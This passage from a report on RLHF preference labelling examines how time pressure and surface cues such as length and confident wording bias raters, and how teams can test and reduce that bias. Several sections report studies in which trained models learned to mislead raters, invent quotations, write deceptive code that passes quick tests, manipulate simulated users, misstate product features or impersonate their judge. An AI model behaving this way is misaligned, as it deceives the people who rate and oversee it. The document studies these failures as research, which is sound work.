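| Wu and Aji: length | Question and kind of planted error | Useful detail, except in the accuracy ratings | Partly |
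| Steyvers and colleagues: length | Question, AI's answer and stated confidence | Extra reasons in longer explanations | Mostly |
| Friedman and colleagues: length | Nothing relevant; each problem had one length | Easier errors in the medium group | No |

Wood and colleagues controlled content better than any of the other studies did. In their small experiment, the longer version of the same arguments still persuaded less knowledgeable students more than the shorter version did. This finding, the results from Steyvers and colleagues, and the accuracy ratings from Wu and Aji make it likely that length can persuade people without informing them.

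None of these studies randomly varied the time allowance, so they can't show how much haste strengthens the effect. They do suggest that if rating instructions favour detail, the instructions should say that it counts only when it is relevant and correct, and raters need enough time to check it. Otherwise, raters who follow the instructions will reward detail that nobody has checked.

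## Whether models trained on human approval learn to mislead hurried raters

Raters accept more wrong answers when the wording is confident or the answer looks thorough. Because RLHF rewards approval, it could teach a model to get wrong answers past raters without making it better at the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with people working under time limits and reported that it happens. Three researchers later reran part of the training and argued that flaws in the set-up had probably caused much of the effect.

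### The experiment

The reading task used passages from QuALITY, a test by Pang and colleagues, that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Each question had two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes from earlier readers. A small model, Llama 2 7B, picked an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct and how sure they were. An average reader covers about 700 words in that time, less than a fifth of the average passage.

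In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests.

These raters were probably more careful than most. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task they kept 10 of 20 students, all with experience in Python. Each group judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model an answer came from.

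The researchers used three automatic scores to stand in for human approval:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments in an earlier study.
- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from about 39,000 ChatbotArena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this rule imitates a quick check. It matched human verdicts almost as closely (a correlation of 0.59) as the verdicts of two people matched each other (0.63).

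### Approval rose and correctness barely moved

The table compares each model before and after RLHF. A rater approved an answer if she was more than 50% confident it was correct.

| Task and training score | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
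| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three comparisons, yet raters accepted far more of the wrong answers.

The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. Indecision may explain part of it, because "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, so raters who were unsure about a correct answer were marked wrong. Indecision can't explain the false positive rates, because raters who were unsure about a wrong answer were marked right.

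The two starting rates for reading, 41.0% and 46.7%, give a rough idea of the noise. Both describe the same starting model, but on different questions, because each comparison used only the questions that both versions got wrong. The choice of questions, and perhaps of raters, therefore changed the rate by about 6 points, while RLHF changed it by about 24.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't account for the increase either.

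Raters might have tried less hard on the answers written after RLHF, so Wen and colleagues measured effort. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both versions. Time is a poor measure of effort there, because raters who always run out of time can't show more effort by taking longer, but the result does suggest that three minutes was too short.

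The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. On 160 of the questions, these models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the three stand-ins. The increase in misleading answers therefore seems to come from rewarding a score that wrong answers can earn, rather than from RLHF itself.

### How wrong answers got past the raters

In the reading task, the model made up quotations and statistics both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, these were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while afterwards they supported the chosen answer. The earlier arguments might also start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which raters noticed. The later arguments were more consistent, with subtler faults, such as mistaken causal claims.

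The programming raters were fooled even though they ran tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from after RLHF could pass all of them. In one example, the model wrote a faulty program both before and after RLHF. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear layout made the error easy for raters to find. The later program passed only 26.8%, but it was hard to read and passed every test the rater wrote. Programs from after RLHF also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first.

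This differs from the surface cues in the earlier experiments because a rater who runs three tests is checking the content. She can still approve a wrong program if the model has learned to pass the kind of test people write in ten minutes, and telling her to ignore length and tone would not help.

### What the time limit can explain

The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it alone can't explain the difference between the two. The experiment also can't show how much a longer limit would have reduced that difference. A rater with time to search the passage could have discovered that a quotation was invented, but she might still have missed a subtle fallacy, however long she had.

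The training scores came from two reward models, both trained on untimed judgements. The experiment therefore tests whether a model trained on a weak stand-in for approval can mislead hurried raters. It doesn't test whether labels from hurried raters produce such a model, which someone setting a time limit would want to know. To find out, researchers could collect labels for the same pairs under a short and a long limit, train one model on each set, and compare how often raters accept each model's wrong answers.

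### The challenge to the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the automatic scores showed the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy slipping. But their trained models also picked the same letter, either always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions, which led them to inspect the code.

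Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model was not given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue more convincingly but can hardly learn to be right more often.

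Chandna and colleagues overstate slightly when they say the original paper doesn't mention these limits, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the paper doesn't point out the omission, and it describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

For their corrected run, they gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer texts. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

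Another run helps to separate the effects of these changes because it kept the new model and instructions but went back to the missing and shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full text clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text in their summary, and this run doesn't support that explanation. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed to the pattern's disappearance.

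Their test is also narrower than the original claim. They don't count it as a failure if reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, although the model may be getting more persuasive without getting more accurate. Even the corrected model was wrong on 28% of questions, and because they did not repeat the human study, nobody knows how many of those wrong answers a rater with three minutes would have accepted.

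They reran only one of the three comparisons. The task-specific reward model was missing the same passage, so its result is open to the same objection. The programming result seems more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

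### The reply

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long source. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still call the result unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving.

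Their own data give the first argument some support. Before RLHF, raters who had the passage and three minutes were right only 57–59% of the time, not much better than the roughly 50% expected from a judge with no passage. But a hurried rater can search for a name or check one quotation, and a reward model without the text can't. Even an occasional check gives the model being trained some reason to quote accurately. The task-specific reward model is also an odd stand-in for hurried people because it learned from people who had no time limit.

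Raters' limited time doesn't justify giving the model a shortened passage when it has to answer the question. Training costs are a reason to shorten the passage, but then the experiment applies mainly to developers who train models on shortened documents.

### Which findings survive

The dispute doesn't affect the error rates from before RLHF, which don't depend on how the later training was done. Selected and trained raters, paid extra for correct judgements, accepted 41–47% of wrong answers about a long passage in three minutes and 30% of wrong programs in ten minutes. These figures shouldn't be applied directly to everyday items, because the wrong option in each reading question had tempted earlier readers.

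The rates measured after RLHF are also still valid as measurements of people. However odd the training was, hurried raters accepted the resulting model's wrong answers 65–70% of the time, even though the model was small.

It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can see the source, has this effect. Later papers don't always mention this uncertainty. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence about standard RLHF.

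*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It proves that training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The same reasoning should apply to persuasive wrong answers. If they make up 25% of a model's answers, training will produce more of them when they make up 40% of its high-scoring answers, and fewer when they make up only 10%. A reward model without access to the passage cannot mark them down, while one with access may push their share of high-scoring answers below 25%. On this account, the effect of RLHF depends on how well the labels and the reward model catch errors, so a short time allowance could determine whether training makes persuasive wrong answers more or less common.

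### Other experiments on training for approval

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward deception. One of them had already found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024). Models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate them, and when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to target those users. That study looked at feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, and Chandna and colleagues argue in their critique that feedback from paid raters is importantly different. It usually is, since raters have instructions and someone may review their work. But a rater with 60 seconds per item may not judge much more carefully than a user.

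El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated people for approval, training models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for political positions in conversations with nearly 77,000 people across three experiments. In one experiment, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

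In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 participants read political texts by models at different stages of training. Training on examples of persuasive arguments made a model more persuasive, but further preference training, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Preference training therefore may not always make a model more convincing. But both studies used models trained to change political opinions, and no one in either study was asked to find errors, so they are weak evidence about rating work.

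In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) more closely matched the situation of a rater who approves an answer without being able to check it. They trained shopping assistants on feedback from an AI that played the customer. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met the requirement. Two hundred people then tried the assistants.

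| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The customers' immediate ratings did not distinguish the two assistants. They couldn't see the product details, so more time to think would not have helped. A rater who can't open the source is in a similar position, however much time she has.

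*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examined how such training changes a model's statements. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate ratings and in 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The objection that the trained model couldn't know the right answer doesn't apply here, because this assistant had the product details. However, the customer who gave the feedback was simulated, and training with real people might produce a smaller effect.

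Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so missing text was not a problem. Accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The trained model began using authoritative language and inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

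That rise and fall matters for the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues, because a model whose accuracy is still improving may get worse with more training. In the work by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as in most rating work, than when the judge saw one at a time.

They also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Of these experiments, this is the closest to giving a rater less time, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster. Human raters would probably notice a solution that contains a fake verdict, so the decline may not be as fast with them.

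## How to tell whether collected labels rest on surface cues

Preference labels record which answers raters chose but not how they chose them. Five tests can show how much those choices depended on surface cues. The first needs only the logged times, while the others cost more because they need verified answers or new judgements.

### Compare logged times with reading times

The reading-time formula gives a minimum time for each item. Two 500-word answers take even a fast reader 3.3 minutes, so a rater who regularly submits labels for such pairs after 90 seconds isn't reading both answers in full.

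In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of more than 550 words a minute and leaves no time to rate them. The researchers kept one very fast annotator's data, partly because the pace stayed consistent. A steady pace is evidence against erratic rushing, but it doesn't rule out skimming, because a rater can skim every pair at the same speed.

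The next step is to plot time against the combined length of the two answers and look for the pilot's rise of 0.42 minutes per hundred words. A flat line suggests that raters skim, or stop reading once they have a favourite. Plotting each rater separately is best, because a few slow raters who happened to get the long items could create a slope in the pooled data. A rising line shows that raters spend more time on longer items, but they may still not have checked any claims.

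de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters skip. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and had 300 people reveal it with the mouse as they read. People skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. Raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). Skipping therefore did no visible harm to agreement, but the answers averaged only about 136 words, and nobody measured whether people missed errors in the parts they skipped.

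Logged times can be too long or too short. A tab left open over lunch adds an hour. Software that stops the clock when the mouse stops can undercount, because a rater reading a source in another window looks idle. Logged times may also include other work, such as writing justifications, as they did in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tried to infer from these times how strongly raters preferred an answer, comparing only judgements by the same person on texts of similar length. The resulting reward model scored 47.2 on a standard test, about the same as one given random values instead of times (47.7) and below one trained on the choices alone (52.6).

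Speed is also an ambiguous sign that raters relied on surface cues. Kaufmann and colleagues note that faster responses often indicate stronger preferences, as when one answer is plainly off topic. Practice speeds people up too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets, and the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Speed and quality changed independently, and the gaps were nearly the same whether or not the annotators agreed on a tweet.

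A very fast rater may also be using an AI system. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors treat very quick completion as one sign of this. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue, and the same approach makes sense when checking for skimming. Slow work isn't necessarily careful either, since the raters who disagreed in the study by de Langis and colleagues read slightly more slowly than those who agreed. Time logs are therefore more useful for choosing which raters and items to test further than for rejecting labels.

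### Plant pairs with a known error

A planted pair tests whether raters catch an error in an answer that looks good. The data team takes a prompt with a settled answer and writes one short, plain, correct reply and one long, confident reply with a verified error. An expert confirms that neither reply contains other mistakes. Wu and Aji built similar pairs, but some of their errors were too absurd to resemble those of a current model.

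Each planted pair needs a second version with the facts swapped, as in the Suez Canal example, and different raters should see the two versions. Careful raters do well on both, while raters who go by appearance do well only when the long reply is correct. Raters who choose at random score about 50% on both. One contractor told Cox that they either choose randomly or deliberately pick the worst output, so random choice is a real possibility. In the work by Hosking and colleagues, more than 97% of distractor pairs passed the attention checks. Those checks can't separate careful raters from raters who go by appearance, because a reply to the wrong prompt looks wrong at a glance.

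Some errors should come near the end of the long reply, which raters are more likely to skip. The errors should also vary in how long they take to check. If raters catch the ones that are quick to check but miss the slower ones, the time limit is a likely cause.

A small number of planted pairs gives only an imprecise estimate of accuracy. A measured accuracy of 33% on 20 independent judgements has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, and on 100 judgements the margin is still about 9. Planted pairs also don't show how common conflicting pairs are in ordinary work, and raters who recognise the planted pairs may check them more carefully than other pairs.

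### Have experts audit ordinary items without a time limit

An audit can show how common conflicting pairs are. Experts check a random sample of ordinary items for as long as they need and record which answer is more correct before seeing the raters' choices. At 66 minutes for a pair of 500-word answers, 100 pairs would take one expert 110 hours.

Suppose that the rushed raters from the simple model of time pressure labelled 1,000 pairs, and that the audit finds 80% of the pairs to be aligned:

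| Kind of pair | Pairs | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 800 | 632 (79%) | 168 |
| Conflicting | 200 | 66 (33%) | 134 |
| All | 1,000 | 698 (70%) | 302 |

The failure on conflicting pairs again doesn't show in the overall figure of 70%. Raters who were right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair would have the same overall figure, but their mistakes wouldn't favour polished answers.

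Counting how often the better-looking answer wins doesn't reveal that raters rely on surface cues. That answer wins 766 of the 1,000 comparisons and is the correct choice in 800, so the raters appear, if anything, to choose it too rarely.

Grouping the pairs by what raters chose is even more misleading. Raters were wrong in 17% of the pairs where they chose the better-looking answer (134 of 766) and in 72% of the pairs where they chose the plainer one (168 of 234). A team that saw only these figures might tell raters to trust appearances more. The audit has to group pairs by which answer is correct, as the table does.

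A random audit of 100 pairs would contain only about 20 conflicting ones, too few to measure raters' accuracy on them well. A cheaper plan is to use the audit to estimate how common conflicting pairs are, and pairs with planted errors to estimate how accurately raters judge them. The combined estimate becomes less reliable the less the planted errors resemble real ones.

### Why agreement between raters isn't enough

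Agreement between raters can't replace the audit, although it takes much less work to measure than correctness. If every rater chose the better-looking answer, they would agree on all 1,000 pairs but be right on only 80% of them, and they would be wrong on every conflicting pair.

Raters can also agree because they all miss the same errors. Suppose one answer in five contains a factual error, and each of two raters independently finds a tenth of these errors and raises no false alarms. The two give the same verdict on 96% of answers, almost always because neither marked anything. Gwet's AC1, the statistic that Hosking and colleagues used, is 0.96 for these verdicts, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.08 because it corrects for far more chance agreement when one verdict is rare. A team that reports only one agreement figure can therefore get a very different impression of the same marks depending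 on which statistic it uses.

Agreement between annotators still indicates how strong a preference is. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, their reward model scored 55.6, three points above the one trained on choices alone. But annotators may agree strongly on a pair because one answer is clearly better or because they share a liking for headings.

### Regress choices on style and correctness

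A regression estimates how much each cue influenced the labels while holding the others fixed. It extends the simple model of time pressure by splitting surface appeal into separate features:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(k + a × C + b₁ × L + b₂ × F + b₃ × T))

C is 1 if experts found A more correct, −1 if they found B more correct, and 0 if they found the two equally correct. L, F and T are the differences between A and B in length, formatting and assertiveness. The constant k measures any tendency to choose the answer on A's side of the screen. If b₁ is clearly above zero, raters tended to choose the longer of two equally correct answers.

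The example above can be solved by hand because it has one surface feature and no constant. The natural logarithm of right choices divided by wrong ones is 1.33 for aligned pairs (79 to 21) and −0.71 for conflicting pairs (33 to 67). Correctness (weight a) and appearance (weight b) favour the same answer in an aligned pair, so a + b = 1.33. They favour different answers in a conflicting pair, so a − b = −0.71. Solving these gives a = 0.31 and b = 1.02, which match the weights used in the example (0.3 and 1) apart from rounding.

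Leaving out C can make raters seem biased toward length when they aren't. If raters ignore length and choose the correct answer 88% of the time, and the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, then the longer answer wins 73% of comparisons. A regression on length alone would give length a weight of about 1.0, almost the same as in the example.

The regression needs verified correctness for every pair, so it can use only audited and planted items. It also can't separate the effects of cues that usually occur together. C doesn't measure usefulness, so a positive b₁ may partly reflect the extra help in longer answers. Adding a measure of how much content each answer has that the other lacks, like the one Hou and colleagues used, would reduce that problem.

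### Chatbot Arena's style control

The best-known public example comes from the website ChatbotArena. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site explained how it adjusts its rankings for style. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds four features to the same formula:

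P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄))

The features Z are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. The division makes differences proportional, so a 20-token gap is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

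LMSYS fitted the weights γ in three ways:

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means that between equally strong models, an answer one normalised unit longer wins about 56% of the time. Lists seem to matter much more when the formula leaves out length, because answers with lists tend to be longer. A team that measured only formatting would blame lists for a preference that depends mostly on length.

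The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone, and length remained the largest influence at 0.238. The tone categories run from very negative to very positive, so they measure cheerfulness, not assertiveness. A team that wants to study confident wording needs its own measure, such as assertiveness ratings from a separate group of people.

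The site is now called Arena and still uses the method. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking switched to the unadjusted version by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for votes that it collects during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company.

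None of these formulas includes whether an answer was correct. The strengths β account for average differences in quality between models, but not for a model being right on one prompt and wrong on the next. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The length weight therefore doesn't measure bias alone, and the adjusted ranking doesn't rank models by accuracy.

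Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system with the same gap. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI also controls for loading time, because its users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suspects that users take the wait as a sign of deeper thought. But the versions of Claude that reason at length before answering are slower and also did better on the harder prompts. Controlling for loading time lowers their rank, and without a measure of correctness, nobody can tell how much of that drop corrects for bias and how much penalizes real quality.

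A team can practise on public data before it pays for an audit. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanies a dataset of 140,000 votes with length and formatting counts. LMArena has also released the ranking code, including the part that handles style. To test for surface judging, the team would need to add its own column for verified correctness to the dataset.

### Re-rate a random subset with more time

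The first four tests can show that raters relied on appearance, but not that the time limit caused it. To test whether it did, the team can run the randomised comparison of short and long time limits on a subset of its own pairs, using new raters and paying both groups by the hour.

The group with the original time limit is essential because about a third of labels may change on a second judgement anyway, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Without that group, a team might attribute this ordinary inconsistency to the extra time.

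The team should compare the two groups' accuracy on conflicting pairs. Suppose more time raises accuracy to the simple model's ample-time figures, 95% on aligned pairs and 73% on conflicting ones. The better-looking answer would then win 81% of all comparisons, up from 77%, because raters would also choose it more often when it is the better answer. A team that tracked only this win rate would wrongly conclude that extra time had made the bias worse. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which answer is better, so the subset must consist of audited or planted pairs.

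About 25 independent judgements of conflicting pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect an improvement that large. Detecting a rise from 33% to 43% would take about 370 per group. If accuracy doesn't improve, the next things to try are sources, which address a lack of expertise, and bonuses, which address a lack of motivation.

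## Ways to make checking fit the time available

A team that finds its labels reflect surface judgements can pay raters to spend longer on each item, or change the items so that careful judgement takes less time. Researchers have measured the effects of several such changes to items, but mostly on single answers rather than pairs, and rarely under a strict time limit.

### More raters or more minutes

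Suppose the budget is 15 paid minutes for a pair of 500-word answers. Each rater needs 6.2 minutes to read everything once and write a reason, so the minutes left for checking are:

checking time = 15 − 6.2 × number of raters

One rater can check about 6 of the 40 claims, as in the worked example. Two raters have 2.6 minutes between them for checking, which is less than one check each. Three raters with 5 minutes each would each need another 1.2 minutes to finish reading and write a reason.

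A majority vote of three raters cancels some random mistakes but not the raters' shared bias toward polished answers. In the simple model of time pressure, a majority of three rushed raters is right in 88% of aligned pairs but only 26% of conflicting ones. Suppose that giving one rater 15 minutes raises the weight on correctness, *a*, from 0.3 to 1, half its ample-time value of 2. That rater is also right in 88% of aligned pairs, and in 50% of conflicting ones. If one pair in five is conflicting, the single rater is right more often overall than the three rushed raters once *a* reaches about 0.7. The weights are invented, so a team would need to test both arrangements on its own planted pairs.

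Real raters also make some of the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited on Prolific whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, while majority votes, averaging 5.5 judgements per sentence, were right 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). If five raters each had an independent 75% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many mistakes fell on the same sentences, where extra votes don't help.

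Extra raters are more useful once each has time to check. If three raters share 45 paid minutes, they can check 6 claims each, or 18 in total if the employer assigns them different claims. One rater could check about 26 in the same 45 minutes, but nobody would catch her mistakes.

Filtering labels by agreement can undo the benefit of careful checking. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed most closely. This removes accidental clicks, but if four raters skim two conflicting answers and one rater checks them, the filter may discard the only label based on checking.

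### Longer allowances and fewer items

Raising the allowance from 15 to 30 minutes doubles the cost of an item and increases the number of claims checked from 6 to 16. A hundred paid hours covers 400 items at 15 minutes, with about 2,300 checks in total, or 200 items at 30 minutes, with about 3,200. The total rises because raters spend a smaller share of their time reading. But the reward model then learns from fewer prompts, which is a loss if most pairs are aligned and skimming would have given the right label anyway.

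Results from Jain and colleagues are consistent with the idea that raters are more accurate when they work more slowly. Raters slowed from about 25 judgements an hour in the project's first wave to 13 in the last, and the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. But the later raters had more practice, and the slower pace is an average that includes three groups with AI assistance, so the extra time may not explain the improvement.

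Ample time does not guarantee agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), specialists comparing professional documents and other work spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

A team can also give raters more time per item by sending them only the items where human judgement is likely to help. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave each verdict a confidence score. They accepted its verdict when the score was above 0.62 and used human majority votes for the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People judged only 15% of the sentences, so the same total rating time would allow almost seven times as long for each one as having people judge them all.

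This approach fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on eight sets of questions and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Jain and colleagues chose their cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

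### Shorter answers and separate fact-checks

If both answers are cut to 250 words and contain half as many claims, a rater with 15 minutes can check about 7 of 20 claims (35%) instead of 6 of 40 (15%). But labels for short answers are weak evidence about which long answers are good. People may also skim short text. The crowdworkers who missed major errors in Wu and Aji's 50-word answers seem to have done this.

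Matching the lengths of two long answers removes length as a surface cue. It doesn't save raters any time, and tone and formatting can still mislead them. A reward model trained only on matched pairs also gets no direct evidence about when extra detail is worth having.

Separating fact-checking from preference judgements saves time when several people judge the same pair. One person checks the claims, and the others see the marked errors before choosing. One 66-minute check and three 6.2-minute preference judgements take 85 minutes in total, while three full comparisons take 199. However, any error the checker misses may mislead all three raters.

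A confident tone can still mislead a separate fact-checker, as it misled the crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues. The researchers suggest that giving knowledgeable annotators precise instructions, several examples and training would reduce the influence of first impressions, though not remove it.

Raters can also judge one claim or passage at a time, which leaves a record of what they examined. Marking passages added only 36 seconds per pair in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues had an AI split questions into parts and send people the parts it was unsure of. On the items where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy by 10 points for questions that needed a web search and by 25 points for questions about long passages. There were only 191 such items across all eight sets, so both figures are rough.

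Splitting the question did not help detect deception, apparently because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Claim-by-claim marking has a similar weakness in ordinary rating work, because every claim in an answer can be true even if the answer leaves out the main point.

### Rubrics with the answers written in

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. It saves raters time when an expert has already worked out what each criterion requires. A rater can apply "gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened" in seconds, but has to do all the research to apply "is historically accurate."

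*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a set of professional tasks from Google DeepMind, uses rubrics that state the expected value or property for each criterion. When three experts independently graded AI-made work on 50 tasks, they agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The study used only the more heavily weighted criteria and left out some that the work easily passed, so agreement on full rubrics could differ.

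The expert who wrote each task spent 3 to 8 hours on it, including collecting files, solving the problem and writing about 71 criteria. If a task takes 5 hours to prepare and the rubric is used for only two answers, preparation takes 2.5 hours per answer. If the rubric is used for 50 answers, that falls to 6 minutes. Detailed rubrics therefore suit prompts that a team uses repeatedly, but not one-off questions from users. They also direct raters' attention to the listed criteria, so raters may ignore a serious error that isn't listed.

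### Skipping items and using specialists

A "could not verify" option means raters don't have to guess. They may need it often, since the annotators in the study by Niwa and colleagues could not settle 29% of claims.

Raters may not skip tasks even when they are allowed to. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors could decline any code review. They declined 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English, although some clearly lacked the knowledge they needed for other reviews. Raters are more likely to skip honestly if the employer pays for the time they spent before skipping, but the employer then has to watch for people who skip to avoid work.

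Skipped items should usually go to someone better qualified. Wang and colleagues removed an item if one rater said neither answer was valid. A team that removed every unverified item in the same way would lose many of the hardest ones, and its reward model would learn little about them.

Specialists save time because they already know some facts and can find others quickly, but their knowledge has to match the item closely. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' Python experience but were still unfamiliar with some of the code libraries they had to review. Specialist time is expensive, so it makes sense to keep it for items that generalists skip or that an audit shows they get wrong.

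### Search results and quoted evidence

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of raters for each. The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident.

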